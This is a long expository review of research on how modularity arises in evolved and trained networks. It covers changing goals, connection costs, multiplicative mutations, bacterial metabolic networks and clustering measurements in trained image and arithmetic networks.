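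The model reproduces both controls. With three inputs and two pairs per goal, the solutions to each goal form a line in three-dimensional space. Two unrelated lines almost never meet there, so the matrix keeps moving around the point where they come closest and solves neither goal well. If the goal stops changing, a modular matrix moves slowly towards the mixed optimum, over a time of order 1/ε. In one three-input example, the penalty on connections is 5ε for the modular matrix and 3.7ε for the fixed goal's optimum.

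But the model's account of evolvability is limited, because in the two-input example a single matrix satisfies both goals and doesn't have to change when the goal switches. The goals are more like two incomplete descriptions of one task, and alternating between them supplies the missing information. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their linear system could solve the goals equally well if it received both at once. No circuit can satisfy both the AND and OR goals at once, because they require different outputs for the same inputs.

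They come closer to that case with goals whose modular solutions differ slightly, by η. For instance, one goal requires the first output to equal the first input, and the other requires it to be 1 + η times as large. Evolution quickly finds the modular region and then moves back and forth between the two solutions. The matrix adapts well if each goal lasts longer than about η/r, where r is the rate of evolution. The speedup disappears if a goal lasts so long that the matrix starts drifting towards the optimum for that goal alone. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the upper limit is about a thousand times the lower one, so the timing need not be precise.

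The speedup in the model also differs from the one in the simulations. The simulations measured the time until a circuit produced all the right outputs. In the model, the outputs are nearly right as soon as the matrix reaches the line, which happens quickly even under a fixed goal. The slow part is the movement along the line to the correct matrix with the smallest entries. Kashtan and colleagues compare this movement to the drift of evolving populations across plateaus of equal fitness. The comparison is reasonable, but the proof does not show that a fixed goal delays correct performance.

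The preference for mixing under a fixed goal also depends on how the cost is defined. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions for a cost based on absolute values, but in the two-input example that cost is the same for (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so it does not favor the mixed solution over the modular one.

### Do natural environments change in the right way?

The theory predicts that organisms in changeable environments should be more modular than those in constant ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this on bacteria, using their metabolic networks, which show which substances a cell can turn into which others. They sorted the species into six classes by habitat, from bacteria that live only in association with a host, through specialised and aquatic bacteria, to those that live in soil. Species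 from more variable habitats had more modular networks.

*Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (Takemoto, 2013) undermines this result. Takemoto re-analyzed the same six classes and almost the same species, 115 in all. With an early version of the database of metabolic reactions, he again found a positive correlation (0.31) between habitat variability and Qm. With the version available in 2011, the correlation was −0.03. Since his method reproduced the original finding on the old data, the difference probably comes from the change in data rather than from his analysis.

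The later versions of the networks had, on average, 59 per cent more substances and 69 per cent more connections. In bacteria that depend on a host, the additions more often included new pathways, which may form modules of their own. In bacteria from variable habitats, more of the new connections ran between substances already in the network, and the modularity of these species fell most. Takemoto offers this as a tentative explanation. The correlation between modularity and the amount of genetic material a species had acquired from other species also weakened, from 0.41 to a statistically insignificant 0.15.

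These results remove a piece of supporting evidence, but they don't refute the theory. The six classes measure roughly how varied a habitat is, but not whether its demands recombine the same subgoals or how often those demands change, and the theory depends on both. Takemoto calls for a better definition of habitat variability.

A modular change in an environment is hard to define. The definition in the 2009 model requires the inputs and outputs to fall into separate groups, with each group of outputs depending only on its own inputs. The XOR circuit would fail this test, because its single output depends on all four inputs. A project at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers to the field work on research problems with a mentor, tried a broader definition. A change of goal would count as modular if one network solved the first goal, another solved the second, and the two differed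 only within a single module. But in a large network, a tenth of the weights may be enough to solve either goal. One could then put all the useful weights in one "module" and leave the rest idle, so any change of goal would count as modular.

The rate of change is another difficulty. In the simulations, populations adapt to every switch through new mutations. Takemoto points out that metabolic networks rewire more slowly than other networks in the cell, which makes rewiring a doubtful explanation for their modules. A bacterium that encounters a new food can also switch on different genes without any mutation. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* builds an alternative theory on this ability. In this theory, one genotype has to produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions, and modules let it add new patterns without disrupting the old ones. This does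 not require goals to fluctuate, so the theory may better explain body parts in plants and animals. It could also explain greater modularity in bacteria from changeable environments, so even a firm correlation between modularity and changeable environments would not have settled which theory is right.

Another possibility is that modularity brings no advantage. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* distinguishes explanations based on a direct benefit, such as robustness or evolvability, from those that treat modules as a side effect, for example of gene duplication. Takemoto had earlier built a growth model of the second kind that reproduced the modularity of metabolic networks without any changes in goals.

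Alternating goals have also failed to produce modules in some simulations. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes gene networks of hosts and parasites in which the target pattern of gene activity kept alternating. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters. When the entire pattern changes, this result agrees with Kashtan and Alon's control, since the old and new targets need not share subgoals. But modularity also failed to increase when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest between host and parasite, although one might have expected those genes to separate from the rest.

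### Replication and gradient descent

The AI Safety Camp project also tried to replicate the retina experiment. The team evolved small networks under a fixed goal and under alternating AND and OR goals, and got non-modular networks in both cases. Varying the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. The replication was not exact, because the team chose parents by a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon had. The team also did not attempt the logic circuits, where the original effect was larger. Still, an effect proposed as a general cause of modularity in living things should survive such changes.

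The team suggested that their search may have been unable to find modular solutions, or that repeated switching between the same two goals may have favoured non-modular networks tuned to that switch. The second could happen because selection rewards a short path between the two solutions, whether or not the network is modular. Modular networks would have a clearer advantage if each goal were new. The team therefore proposed drawing goals at random from a large set with the same subgoals, so that goals rarely or never repeat.

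The 2009 model in effect uses gradient descent, although none of this work did so explicitly. Moving every weight in the direction that raises fitness is the same as moving it to lower a loss, and the model's penalty on squared entries is an L2 penalty. The proof therefore applies to a linear network with a single layer of weights, trained by gradient descent in very small steps.

It does not extend to networks with hidden layers. The rotated copying network from the first section computes the same function as the modular one, so goals that determine the function still don't determine whether the hidden units mix their inputs. The two networks also recover equally fast when the goal changes. Gradient descent changes the weights of the rotated network by a rotated version of the changes it makes in the modular network, so the two still compute the same function after every step. An L2 penalty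 does not alter this. A search by single mutations, however, can take advantage of the modular network's separate channels. The symmetry between the two networks holds exactly only for linear units and plain gradient descent. A nonlinear function between the layers breaks it, and so does a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, such as the widely used Adam algorithm. Experiments have to show whether these differences are enough to favour modules.

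There is little direct evidence from such experiments. The camp team suggested a task in which the network is given two handwritten digits side by side and must output *a* times the first plus *b* times the second, where *a* and *b* change during training. The network does not receive *a* and *b* as inputs, so it has to adapt to them through the loss. Recognising the digits remains useful throughout, and only the final combination changes.

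One informal test followed this proposal. In the varying condition, a and b were random non-zero whole numbers between −8 and 8, replaced every 10 passes through the data. After 90 passes, both were set to 1 for the final 10. The comparison networks learned to add the digits for all 100 passes. To estimate modularity, the experimenter replaced one of the two digits and measured how much the network's activity changed, relative to the activity's overall size. This change should be smaller if each digit has its own units, because many units would then stay the same. It averaged 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with the varying one, over around four runs of each. Once or twice, the network with varying goals failed to learn anything.

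Varying the goal clearly had an effect, but the measure cannot show that it produced modules. The measure uses the ordinary distance between two patterns of activity, which doesn't change when a rotation mixes separate channels. In the copying networks, changing the inputs from 3 and 1 to 3 and 2 moves the hidden activity by exactly 1, whether the channels are separate or mixed. A lower value could also mean that the network became less sensitive to differences between digits. Ablation would be a better test of modularity.

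*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* comes closer to measuring evolvability because it tests how networks adapt to goals they were not previously trained on. It alternates an image classifier between recognising birds and recognising dogs, and trains another classifier only on birds for comparison. Both networks then learn to recognise cats and ships, and comparing their filters (small grids of weights that respond to local patterns in the image) before and after shows how much they had to change. But unlike the two halves of the retina, birds and dogs have no known list of shared subgoals, so it is hard to predict which modules the alternation should produce.

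## Do connection costs produce modules in evolved networks?

Changing goals can produce modules only if an environment keeps recombining the same subgoals at a suitable pace, and it is unclear how many natural environments do. Connection costs apply even in an environment that never changes. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and signals take longer to travel along long ones, so an animal with less wiring has an advantage. In 1899, the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested that selection for economical wiring might create modules as a side effect. According to Clune and colleagues, nobody had tested this in evolving networks. The nearest attempt, from 1992, used networks that learned but did not evolve. They became more modular when training also favoured short connections, but a later study with other learning algorithms did not reproduce the result.

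### A price on wiring

Clune and colleagues evolved networks on the eight-pixel retina task with the goal fixed at L-AND-R. They ran 100 trials of 25,000 generations each. Selection rewarded accuracy alone in 50 trials, and in the other 50 it also favoured a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The pixels sit at fixed positions in a row, one unit apart, and the simulation places the hidden units wherever they make this sum smallest.

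Squaring the lengths makes long connections add disproportionately to the connection cost. For example, if only horizontal distance counts, a hidden unit that reads the four left pixels has the lowest connection cost when it sits in the middle of them. Two pixels are then 0.5 away and two are 1.5 away, so the cost is 2 × 0.25 + 2 × 2.25 = 5. A unit for the four right pixels also has a cost of 5. A single unit that reads all eight pixels has as many connections as those two units together, but its cost is 42, compared with their total of 10.

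Accuracy had to matter more than connection cost, since a network with no connections has the lowest cost. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two networks at random. In 75 per cent of these comparisons, it compares only their accuracy. In the other 25 per cent, a network wins if it is at least as good as the other on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them. If neither wins, the algorithm takes the one with fewer similar competitors. When two networks are equally accurate, the one with the lower cost therefore has an advantage. The results were similar when cost counted in every comparison.

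| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right pixels in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with a pair of units that solve the two halves | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Median generations to adapt from L-AND-R to L-OR-R | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from L-OR-R to L-AND-R | 222.5 | 12 |

For the second row, Clune and colleagues split each final network into the two modules that gave the highest Q and checked whether one contained the left pixels and the other the right pixels. There are 35 ways to divide eight pixels into two groups of four, so a random division would seldom pass. They call this functional modularity, but it tests structure and doesn't involve ablation. The test in the third row doesn't involve ablation either, but it comes closer to testing function because it requires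 one unit whose output always indicates whether there is an object on the left, and another that does the same for the right.

The median network evolved with a connection cost classified all 256 images correctly, while the median network selected for accuracy alone still got about five wrong. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because networks with fewer units and connections have fewer parameters to optimise, and because a mutation in one module is less likely to disrupt the other.

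To measure evolvability, they collected 50 perfect networks from each treatment, made 1,000 copies of each, and let the copies evolve towards the other goal. Collecting 50 perfect L-AND-R networks took 110 trials with a connection cost and 320 without. The networks that had evolved under a cost adapted about 20 times faster in both directions. But the cost still applied while they adapted, so part of the difference may come from its effect on the search rather than from the structure of the starting network.

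### Why are the cheapest networks modular?

Clune and colleagues mapped the best retina networks by modularity (Q) and connection cost. Their search algorithm rewarded networks for accuracy and for differing from those already found, so it explored all combinations of cost and Q. Perfect high-cost networks could be modular or non-modular. Below a cost of about 125, Q rose as cost fell, and the lowest-cost perfect networks were highly modular. Many trials with a connection cost ended in this part of the map, but no trials without one did.

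The task explains the shape of the map. The detector for the right half doesn't need the left pixels, so a network that keeps the halves apart can leave out every connection between them until the last step. A fully connected first layer has 8 × 8 = 64 connections, whereas eight units that each read only one half need 32. A tangled network can't just delete the other 32, because its later layers use them to cancel the mixing of left and right inputs. Its descendants have to be rewired as they lose connections, and the populations did move gradually from the region of tangled networks with many connections to the region of modular networks with few. In 44 per cent of trials, they did not reach a clean split between left and right.

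A cost based on connection length tends to group the left pixels whatever the task requires, because they are next to one another. Two controls address this. In one, the cost was the number of connections, and Q and accuracy again rose well above the values for networks selected for accuracy alone. In the other, Clune and colleagues scrambled the positions of the pixels at the start of each trial, so that left and right pixels were interleaved. Median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the value with the pixels in order.

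Another control replaced the connection cost with a random number, which selection favoured in the same way. This had no comparable effect, so adding a second objective does not by itself create modules. Clune and colleagues also removed the cost and instead made mutations that delete a connection up to ten times as likely as mutations that add one. The networks did not become sparser or more modular.

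The result also held for other tasks, including one that required five separate XOR functions and one that required nested XORs. On both, networks evolved with a connection cost developed a separate module for each separable part in nearly every trial. Another group that had read a preprint of the paper found that a connection cost also led to modules in evolved designs for computer chips.

A last control used a task with no useful subproblems. The network had to report whether any four pixels were on, which depends on all eight. A connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the ordinary retina task, so at least part of the increase in Q must come from something other than modules matching subproblems.

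### How much of the increase is only sparseness?

Sparse networks tend to have a high Q even when their wiring is random, because a few randomly placed connections leave larger gaps than many do. Espinosa-Soto (2018) demonstrates this in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* with random networks of ten nodes. The average Q was 0.28 for networks with 20 connections and 0.14 for those with 50. The difference disappeared when he compared each network with randomly rewired networks that had the same number of connections per node.

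Clune and colleagues reported the raw Q, and also found that random networks with low connection costs are more modular than those with high costs, whether or not they solve a task. Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.42 would therefore occur in any network that lost as many connections, so the rise overstates how much the connection cost reorganised the networks. The detectors for the left and right halves are better evidence of reorganisation, because sparseness alone gives no reason to expect a network to separate the pixels in the way that suits the task, or to contain a unit that solves half of it.

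Espinosa-Soto also asked whether sparseness could explain the modules in real gene networks. For 12 networks that control development in plants and animals, he calculated how many standard deviations each network's modularity was above the average for its rewired copies. All 12 values were positive, ranging from 0.4 to 11.3. If sparseness were the whole explanation, about half should have been negative.

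Espinosa-Soto then simulated gene networks that first had to produce one pattern of gene activity and later a second pattern as well. Some genes had the same state in both patterns and the others had to switch. Selection for the second pattern separated these two groups, and the networks' modularity score rose from −0.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. In networks with more than twice as many connections, the score still rose, from 0.1 to 1.3. The networks did not lose connections as they became modular. He concludes that sparseness is neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity in gene networks, but that it amplifies other pressures that produce modules.

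This limits the connection-cost theory but does not refute it. In these simulations, mutation rates determined the number of connections, and connections carried no fitness penalty. A connection cost makes networks sparse through selection, which removes the connections a network can best do without. The deletion-biased mutations in Clune and colleagues' control removed connections regardless of their usefulness, which may be why they failed to produce modules.

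### Does a cost always favour modules?

Clune and colleagues found that combining a connection cost with changing goals produced higher modularity than either did alone. Changing goals without a connection cost also produced modular networks if the goal switched at a suitable rate, an effect that the AI Safety Camp team could not reproduce. At the best rate, changing goals were about as effective as a connection cost under a fixed goal. When the goal changed too slowly, the connection cost was more effective.

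Kashtan and Alon's logic circuits seem to contradict this. Their modular circuits quickly lost their modularity under a fixed goal when selection also favoured small circuits. That pressure is also a cost, but it helped to destroy modules, whereas the connection cost in the retina networks created them.

The two penalties apply to different features of a network. Kashtan and Alon's penalty applied to gates, so under a fixed goal it favoured the tangled circuit with 10 gates over the modular one with 11. A modular circuit with 10 gates would have had no advantage over the many tangled ones of that size.

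In other cases a tangled circuit needs fewer gates than a modular one. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes circuits that had to compute (x EQ y) AND (w EQ z), where EQ is true if its two inputs are equal. Building each part separately takes five NAND gates for each EQ and two for the AND, or 12 in all, which is how many the evolved modular circuits had. The smallest possible circuit has 11 gates, and the evolved circuits of that size were tangled. Each gate reduced fitness, so selection for a fixed goal favored the tangled design.

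Every NAND gate has exactly two inputs, so 11 gates have 22 incoming connections and 12 gates have 24. Penalizing connections would therefore rank these circuits in the same order as penalizing gates, so the circuits don't support a general rule that penalties on parts produce non-modular networks and penalties on connections produce modules. The more important difference is whether a network can drop individual connections. A unit in the retina network can have anywhere from zero to eight incoming connections, and units carry no penalty. The network can therefore reduce its penalty by dropping connections between its halves, even if it needs a few more units to do so. A NAND gate can't drop an input, so a circuit can reduce its penalty only by losing a whole gate. Evolution can often remove a gate by making another one serve both halves of the problem.

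Both systems can compute XOR, but a connection cost led to separate XOR modules in networks whose units can take any number of inputs, whereas pressure for small circuits broke up such modules in logic circuits built from two-input gates. The comparison isn't perfect, because the five-XOR task has a separate output for each function and the logic circuits have to combine the results of theirs. A cost based on wire length might also favour modules in the logic circuits, if tangled designs need longer wires, but these experiments did not include such a cost.

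Penalizing the strength of connections can have a different effect from penalizing their number. In the solvable model of the previous section, the squared penalty was lower for mixed rows than for modular ones, whereas a penalty on the number of non-zero entries would be lower for modular rows. The exact form of the penalty also matters for networks that learn by gradient descent, which does not delete connections by itself.

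### Sparse networks without a cost

In a rival account by Friedlander and colleagues, modules evolve because mutations multiply weights by random numbers rather than adding to them, and neither a connection cost nor a changing goal is necessary. Their simplest example has two weights, x and y, and any pair that adds to 1 is a perfect solution. Populations with additive mutations spread along the whole line of solutions, while those with multiplicative mutations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one connection has almost vanished.

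All points on the line are equally fit, so the difference must come from how populations move along it. If a typical mutation changes a weight by 10 per cent, a weight of 1 moves by 0.1, but a weight of 0.01 moves by only 0.001. Populations therefore move quickly through the middle of the line and slowly near its ends, where they accumulate. Multiplication can also shrink weights on average. A mutation is as likely to multiply a weight by 0.5 as by 1.5, and one of each leaves it at 0.75 of its original size. This shrinkage speeds up the process but isn't essential, as Friedlander and colleagues got similar results with multipliers that were equally likely to enlarge or shrink a weight by the same factor.

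There is a biological reason to expect multiplicative mutations. A mutation typically adds to or subtracts from the energy with which two molecules bind, and the strength of their interaction depends exponentially on that energy, so the mutation multiplies the strength by some factor.

Sparse networks are not necessarily modular. Friedlander and colleagues evolved networks with two layers of weights, three inputs and three outputs toward a goal in which every output depended on every input. The evolved networks had six near-zero weights, the most a perfect solution allowed, but did not divide into separate channels. When the goal consisted of independent blocks, each with its own inputs and outputs, the networks divided into the same blocks. Multiplicative mutations removed connections the goal did not require, which left modules only if the goal was separable. The same reasoning applies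 to a connection cost, and explains why networks evolved with one were more modular on the ordinary retina task than on the indivisible one.

The account also has limits. It works only if selection is not too strict, because networks sometimes had to become less modular for a while before they could improve, and strict selection trapped them in poor, non-modular arrangements. The models are also linear. Friedlander and colleagues could not think of an experiment on organisms that would compare the two kinds of mutation, because they regard biological mutations as inherently multiplicative.

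The experiments of Clune and colleagues do not distinguish between the two accounts. Their mutations moved weights up or down by a step or added and deleted whole connections, and in a version with real-valued weights, mutations added random amounts to the weights. Clune and colleagues showed that a connection cost produces modules under additive mutations, which tend not to produce them on their own. Friedlander and colleagues expect the two mechanisms to reinforce each other, and a biological network could be subject to both.

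### Hierarchy and forgetting

If a connection cost removes whatever a task does not require, it should also reveal other aspects of the task's structure. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, tested this for hierarchy, in which modules combine into larger modules. Their main task had eight inputs, each 0 or 1. An engineer would apply AND to each pair of inputs, XOR to each pair of results, and AND to the two remaining values. For the input 00 11 01 11, the first step gives 0 1 0 1, the second gives 1 1 and the third gives 1. Fitness depended only on the final value, so the networks could compute it in other ways.

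Networks with a connection cost became more hierarchical as well as more modular. Their units also computed more of the intermediate results, such as whether both inputs of a pair were 1. Networks selected only for performance eventually reached similar scores but tended to combine all the inputs in the first layer. When Mengistu and colleagues switched to a new goal that shared some of the subproblems, the networks with a connection cost adapted faster in all three pairs of goals tested.

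Modularity and hierarchy were closely correlated (0.92), so it is hard to tell from this which of them speeds up adaptation. Mengistu and colleagues therefore added a treatment that selected for high performance, low connection cost and low modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those selected for performance alone, but they were more hierarchical, solved more of the subproblems and still adapted faster.

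Mengistu and colleagues conclude that hierarchy helps adaptation independently of modularity. Their experiment shows that a connection cost can make networks adaptable without making them modular, which weakens the inference that modularity caused the fast adaptation in the retina experiment. But the non-modular networks also had few connections, and they suggest that sparse networks may adapt faster because there are fewer connections to optimise. This treatment does not separate the effect of hierarchy from that of sparseness.

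Another possible benefit is better learning within a lifetime. A network that learns a new skill usually changes the connections that encode its old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, reasoned that modules could reduce this interference if a network could switch learning on in one module and off in the others. They evolved networks for a task in which a simulated animal forages, and a connection cost made the networks better at learning new skills while retaining old ones.

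The benefit has not appeared in every such experiment. *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks* used a similar foraging task and found that a connection cost made no difference to performance. A signal spread through one region of the network so that only the connections there could change, whether or not the region was a structural module. Groups of units with separate functions formed during learning. Plausibly, retaining skills depends on confining changes to one part of the network. Modular wiring can help with this, but it may add little when another mechanism already does it.

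### By-product or adaptation?

Selection for lower connection costs does not act on modularity directly, so the modules in the retina networks began as a by-product. Biologists call such a feature a spandrel, after the triangular spaces that necessarily form between arches. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* presents the experiment as a challenge to the exclusive focus on selective forces as the origin of modularity. This is a little misleading, because a connection cost is itself a selective force.

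Clune and colleagues think it may be too hasty to call modules a "spandrel". Modules also make adaptation faster, so selection could preserve them for that reason once they exist. A connection cost could solve a problem for theories based on evolvability by supplying the first modules, since selection can't favour modules for speeding up adaptation until there are enough of them to speed it up noticeably. Networks that evolved under both a cost and changing goals were highly modular, which fits this proposal but does not test it, because the cost was never removed. A more direct test would remove the cost after the modules had formed and compare fixed with changing goals. If the modules decayed under a fixed goal but persisted under changing ones, selection for adaptability would be maintaining them.

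*Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments* comes closer to such a test, because its modular logic circuits had a higher cost than the non-modular ones. Four populations lived in four places, each with a goal that combined EQ, XOR and AND in a different way, and migrants moved between neighbouring places. In some simulations, the population of one randomly chosen place died out every 100 generations and migrants competed to replace it. With these extinctions, the circuits reached a Qm of 0.40. Qm was 0.16 without extinctions, and 0.14 with extinctions but the same goal everywhere.

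The modular circuits had one gate more than necessary on average, which reduced their fitness by 0.05. Selection for fewer gates would have removed them, so only their ability to adapt can explain why they persisted. After an extinction, migrants with modules for different halves of the local goal could mate, and their offspring might solve the whole goal at once. Extinctions also changed which lineages survived. In simulations without recombination, the ancestors of the surviving circuits had successfully moved to a new place about once every 260 generations with extinctions, but less than once every 10,000 generations without them. Local extinctions thus exposed the surviving lineages to changing goals even though each place's goal stayed the same.

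Modules can therefore arise without any benefit of their own, and they can also persist despite a disadvantage because they help a lineage adapt. The explanation may differ between kinds of biological network. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* argues that the structural modules in protein networks may be by-products without a function. It accepts that cells organise their functions in modules, but leaves open whether selection favoured that organisation. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules are a by-product of another pressure, the need to produce several patterns of gene activity.

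The case for connection costs is strongest for brains, where several studies have found that the layout of neurons and fibres keeps total wiring short. The case is more speculative for networks inside cells. Clune and colleagues suggest that an extra step in a signalling pathway may delay an urgent response, that the DNA near a gene has room for only a limited number of regulatory proteins, and that a protein has limited surface for binding other proteins. But they leave open whether selection in cells is strong enough to act on these costs.

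## Are ordinarily trained networks modular?

Most artificial neural networks train on a fixed task with no penalty on connections, so they develop under none of the pressures described so far. The rotated copying network suggests that such training should leave a network's parts mixed. But that network is a linear toy model, so researchers have examined real trained networks.

### Clusters in the weights

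Filan and colleagues measured the n-cut of several kinds of image classifier. The simplest were perceptrons, feed-forward networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. These had four hidden layers of 256 units each and learned to classify small images of handwritten digits or clothing. The others were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect the same local pattern anywhere in it. Each filter produces a channel, which Filan and colleagues treated as one unit. A small convolutional network learned to classify the same digits and clothing, and a larger one, VGG, sorted colour photographs into ten classes.

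They trained five networks for each setting, then pruned them in stages, with further training, until 90 per cent of the weights were gone. The table shows averages for networks trained without any regulariser.

| Network and images | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
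| Perceptron, clothing | 9.88 | 10.08 | 5 of 5 |
| Perceptron, clothing, pruned | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 10.69 | 10.67 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, clothing | 10.64 | 10.67 | 1 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, clothing, pruned | 10.38 | 10.06 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, photographs, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |

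Before training, the perceptrons had an n-cut between 10.2 and 10.4, so training made them slightly more clusterable. They differed from their shuffled copies consistently but only slightly, by 1.4 per cent for the digit networks before pruning and 3.3 per cent after. Pruning lowered the n-cut of these networks by 1.14, but it also lowered that of the shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the drop came from sparsity alone. But when Filan and colleagues shuffled only the surviving weights, the n-cut was lower than after a full shuffle, which suggests that pruning had also tended to remove connections between groups.

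The convolutional networks did not follow this pattern. The VGG networks were much less clusterable than their shuffled copies. Training may have arranged their large weights so that they connect groups to each other, or concentrated them on a few channels, and shuffling would undo either arrangement. The effects of regularisers also varied. With an L2 penalty, the small convolutional networks trained on digits were much more clusterable than their shuffled copies (an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25), but after pruning they were less clusterable than the copies. The VGG networks became clusterable only when Filan and colleagues combined pruning with dropout, which turns off random units during training.

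Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, by 1 to 7 per cent. Inception-V3 had an n-cut of only 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its modularity probably comes from the parallel branches its designers built into it.

A network can be reliably more clustered than its shuffled copies without its clusters matching parts of the task. Filan and colleagues had perceptrons memorise 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, a task with no subproblems. All ten networks trained without dropout succeeded, and after pruning their n-cut was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffled copies, a slightly larger gap than for the digit networks. The earlier networks that failed to learn random labels showed no such gap,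 even after 1,000 passes through the data. Learning therefore creates some clustering even when the task has no parts.

A separable task can increase the effect. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to output the last digit of their sum. In the control version, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.72 for the sums and 0.11 for the control, but with clothing instead of digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35. Filan and colleagues also mixed digit recognition with a second task, counting vertical lines. They expected the network to devote different regions to each task, but the n-cut fell between the values for the two tasks alone.

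### Do the clusters do distinct jobs?

These early results concern only the wiring of image classifiers. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) also tested what the clusters do. They clustered units either by the weights between them or by the correlation of their activity across images. They then split each cluster by layer, silenced these groups one at a time, and recorded the drop in accuracy. For comparison, they silenced 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

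For each cluster, Hod and colleagues calculated the share p of random groups that did more damage, with a small correction for ties and rounding. A network's score is the average of −log p. It should be about 0.98 if the clusters are no different from random groups, and it rises steeply when some clusters do more damage than nearly all the random groups. Across five networks and four ways of clustering, the 20 scores ranged from 1.10 to 2.54, all above 0.98. The networks thus contained more highly important clusters than chance would produce.

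But the typical cluster was not especially important. In 13 of the 20 cases, a second measure, average damage, was lower for the clusters than for random groups of units. A few clusters were crucial, while many others mattered less than a random group.

The clusters also did not usually specialise in particular classes. If one cluster recognised dogs and another ships, silencing either should harm one class far more than the rest. Hod and colleagues measured the difference between the worst-affected and least-affected class. In all 20 cases, this difference was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups. In VGG-16, one of the ImageNet networks, silencing a cluster did more total damage than silencing random units, but the damage was spread more evenly across the classes.

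Hod and colleagues used gradient descent to construct, for each group of units, an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, though not in the small convolutional ones, clusters responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs. This suggests that the units in a cluster respond to related visual features, which several classes may share.

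Redundancy could produce some of these results, since near-copies of a unit would tend to end up in the same cluster and respond to the same image. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that redundancy explains all of them. Clustering by activity should detect copies more readily than clustering by weights, but it did not reliably find more important groups. VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty should contain fewer copies, but their clusters were still important more often than expected by chance in most tests.

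The method can't identify which subtask a cluster performs, so it doesn't show a double dissociation. The most direct evidence linking clusters to parts of a task comes from perceptrons trained on the two-digit sums. Almost all the clusters in their first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons showed much less preference. Hod and colleagues present this as an illustration, based on correlations with the pixels, and didn't ablate the clusters.

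### Different operations, shared weights

Csordás and colleagues started from known functions instead of clusters and applied their weight masks to two arithmetic tasks that give a network opposite opportunities. Both tasks used two-digit numbers as input and required only the last two digits of the answer.

In the first task, the network had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an extra input. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encouraged sharing, although a modular solution would keep the two calculations separate. In the second task, the network had to compute a + b and c + d from four input numbers. Each sum had its own input and output units, but the network could have used the same adder for both.

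Csordás and colleagues trained a feed-forward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on each task. The feed-forward network received the two pairs of numbers in separate passes, because it could not have used one adder for both at the same time. After training, the researchers found the weights needed for each operation, deleted them, and tested both operations again. Random guessing would be about 1 per cent accurate.

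| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on that operation | Accuracy on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feed-forward | those for multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | those for multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feed-forward | those for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | those for c + d | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
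| LSTM | those for c + d | 2% | 99% |

Addition and multiplication used only partly separate weights. The feed-forward network could still multiply fairly well without the addition weights, but it could not add without the multiplication weights. This is partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights, so deleting them did more damage. Most of the sharing occurred in the first and last layers, where both operations have to use the same units. Csordás and colleagues conclude that training has some tendency to give different functions different weights, though perhaps not enough to prevent interference.

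When only the addition weights were kept, the feed-forward network usually added the numbers in multiplication problems. The LSTM instead tended to give a number that was neither the sum nor the product, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

### The same operation, learned twice

The two additions barely depended on each other's weights, so the networks had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers. Separate input and output units account for some of this separation, since weights attached to them can't be shared. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test with deletions only in the hidden layers. In the LSTM, deleting the hidden weights for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum to 16 per cent and left c + d at 97 per cent. The separation was weaker in the feed-forward network, where the figures were 7 and 62 per cent.

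The masks can detect shared weights when they exist. Csordás and colleagues tested this by copying the input and output weights of one pair of numbers to the other in a trained feed-forward network. The hidden layers then received both pairs in the same form, and the masks showed almost complete sharing. The test also shows that a network with one adder is possible and easy to construct, even though training didn't produce one.

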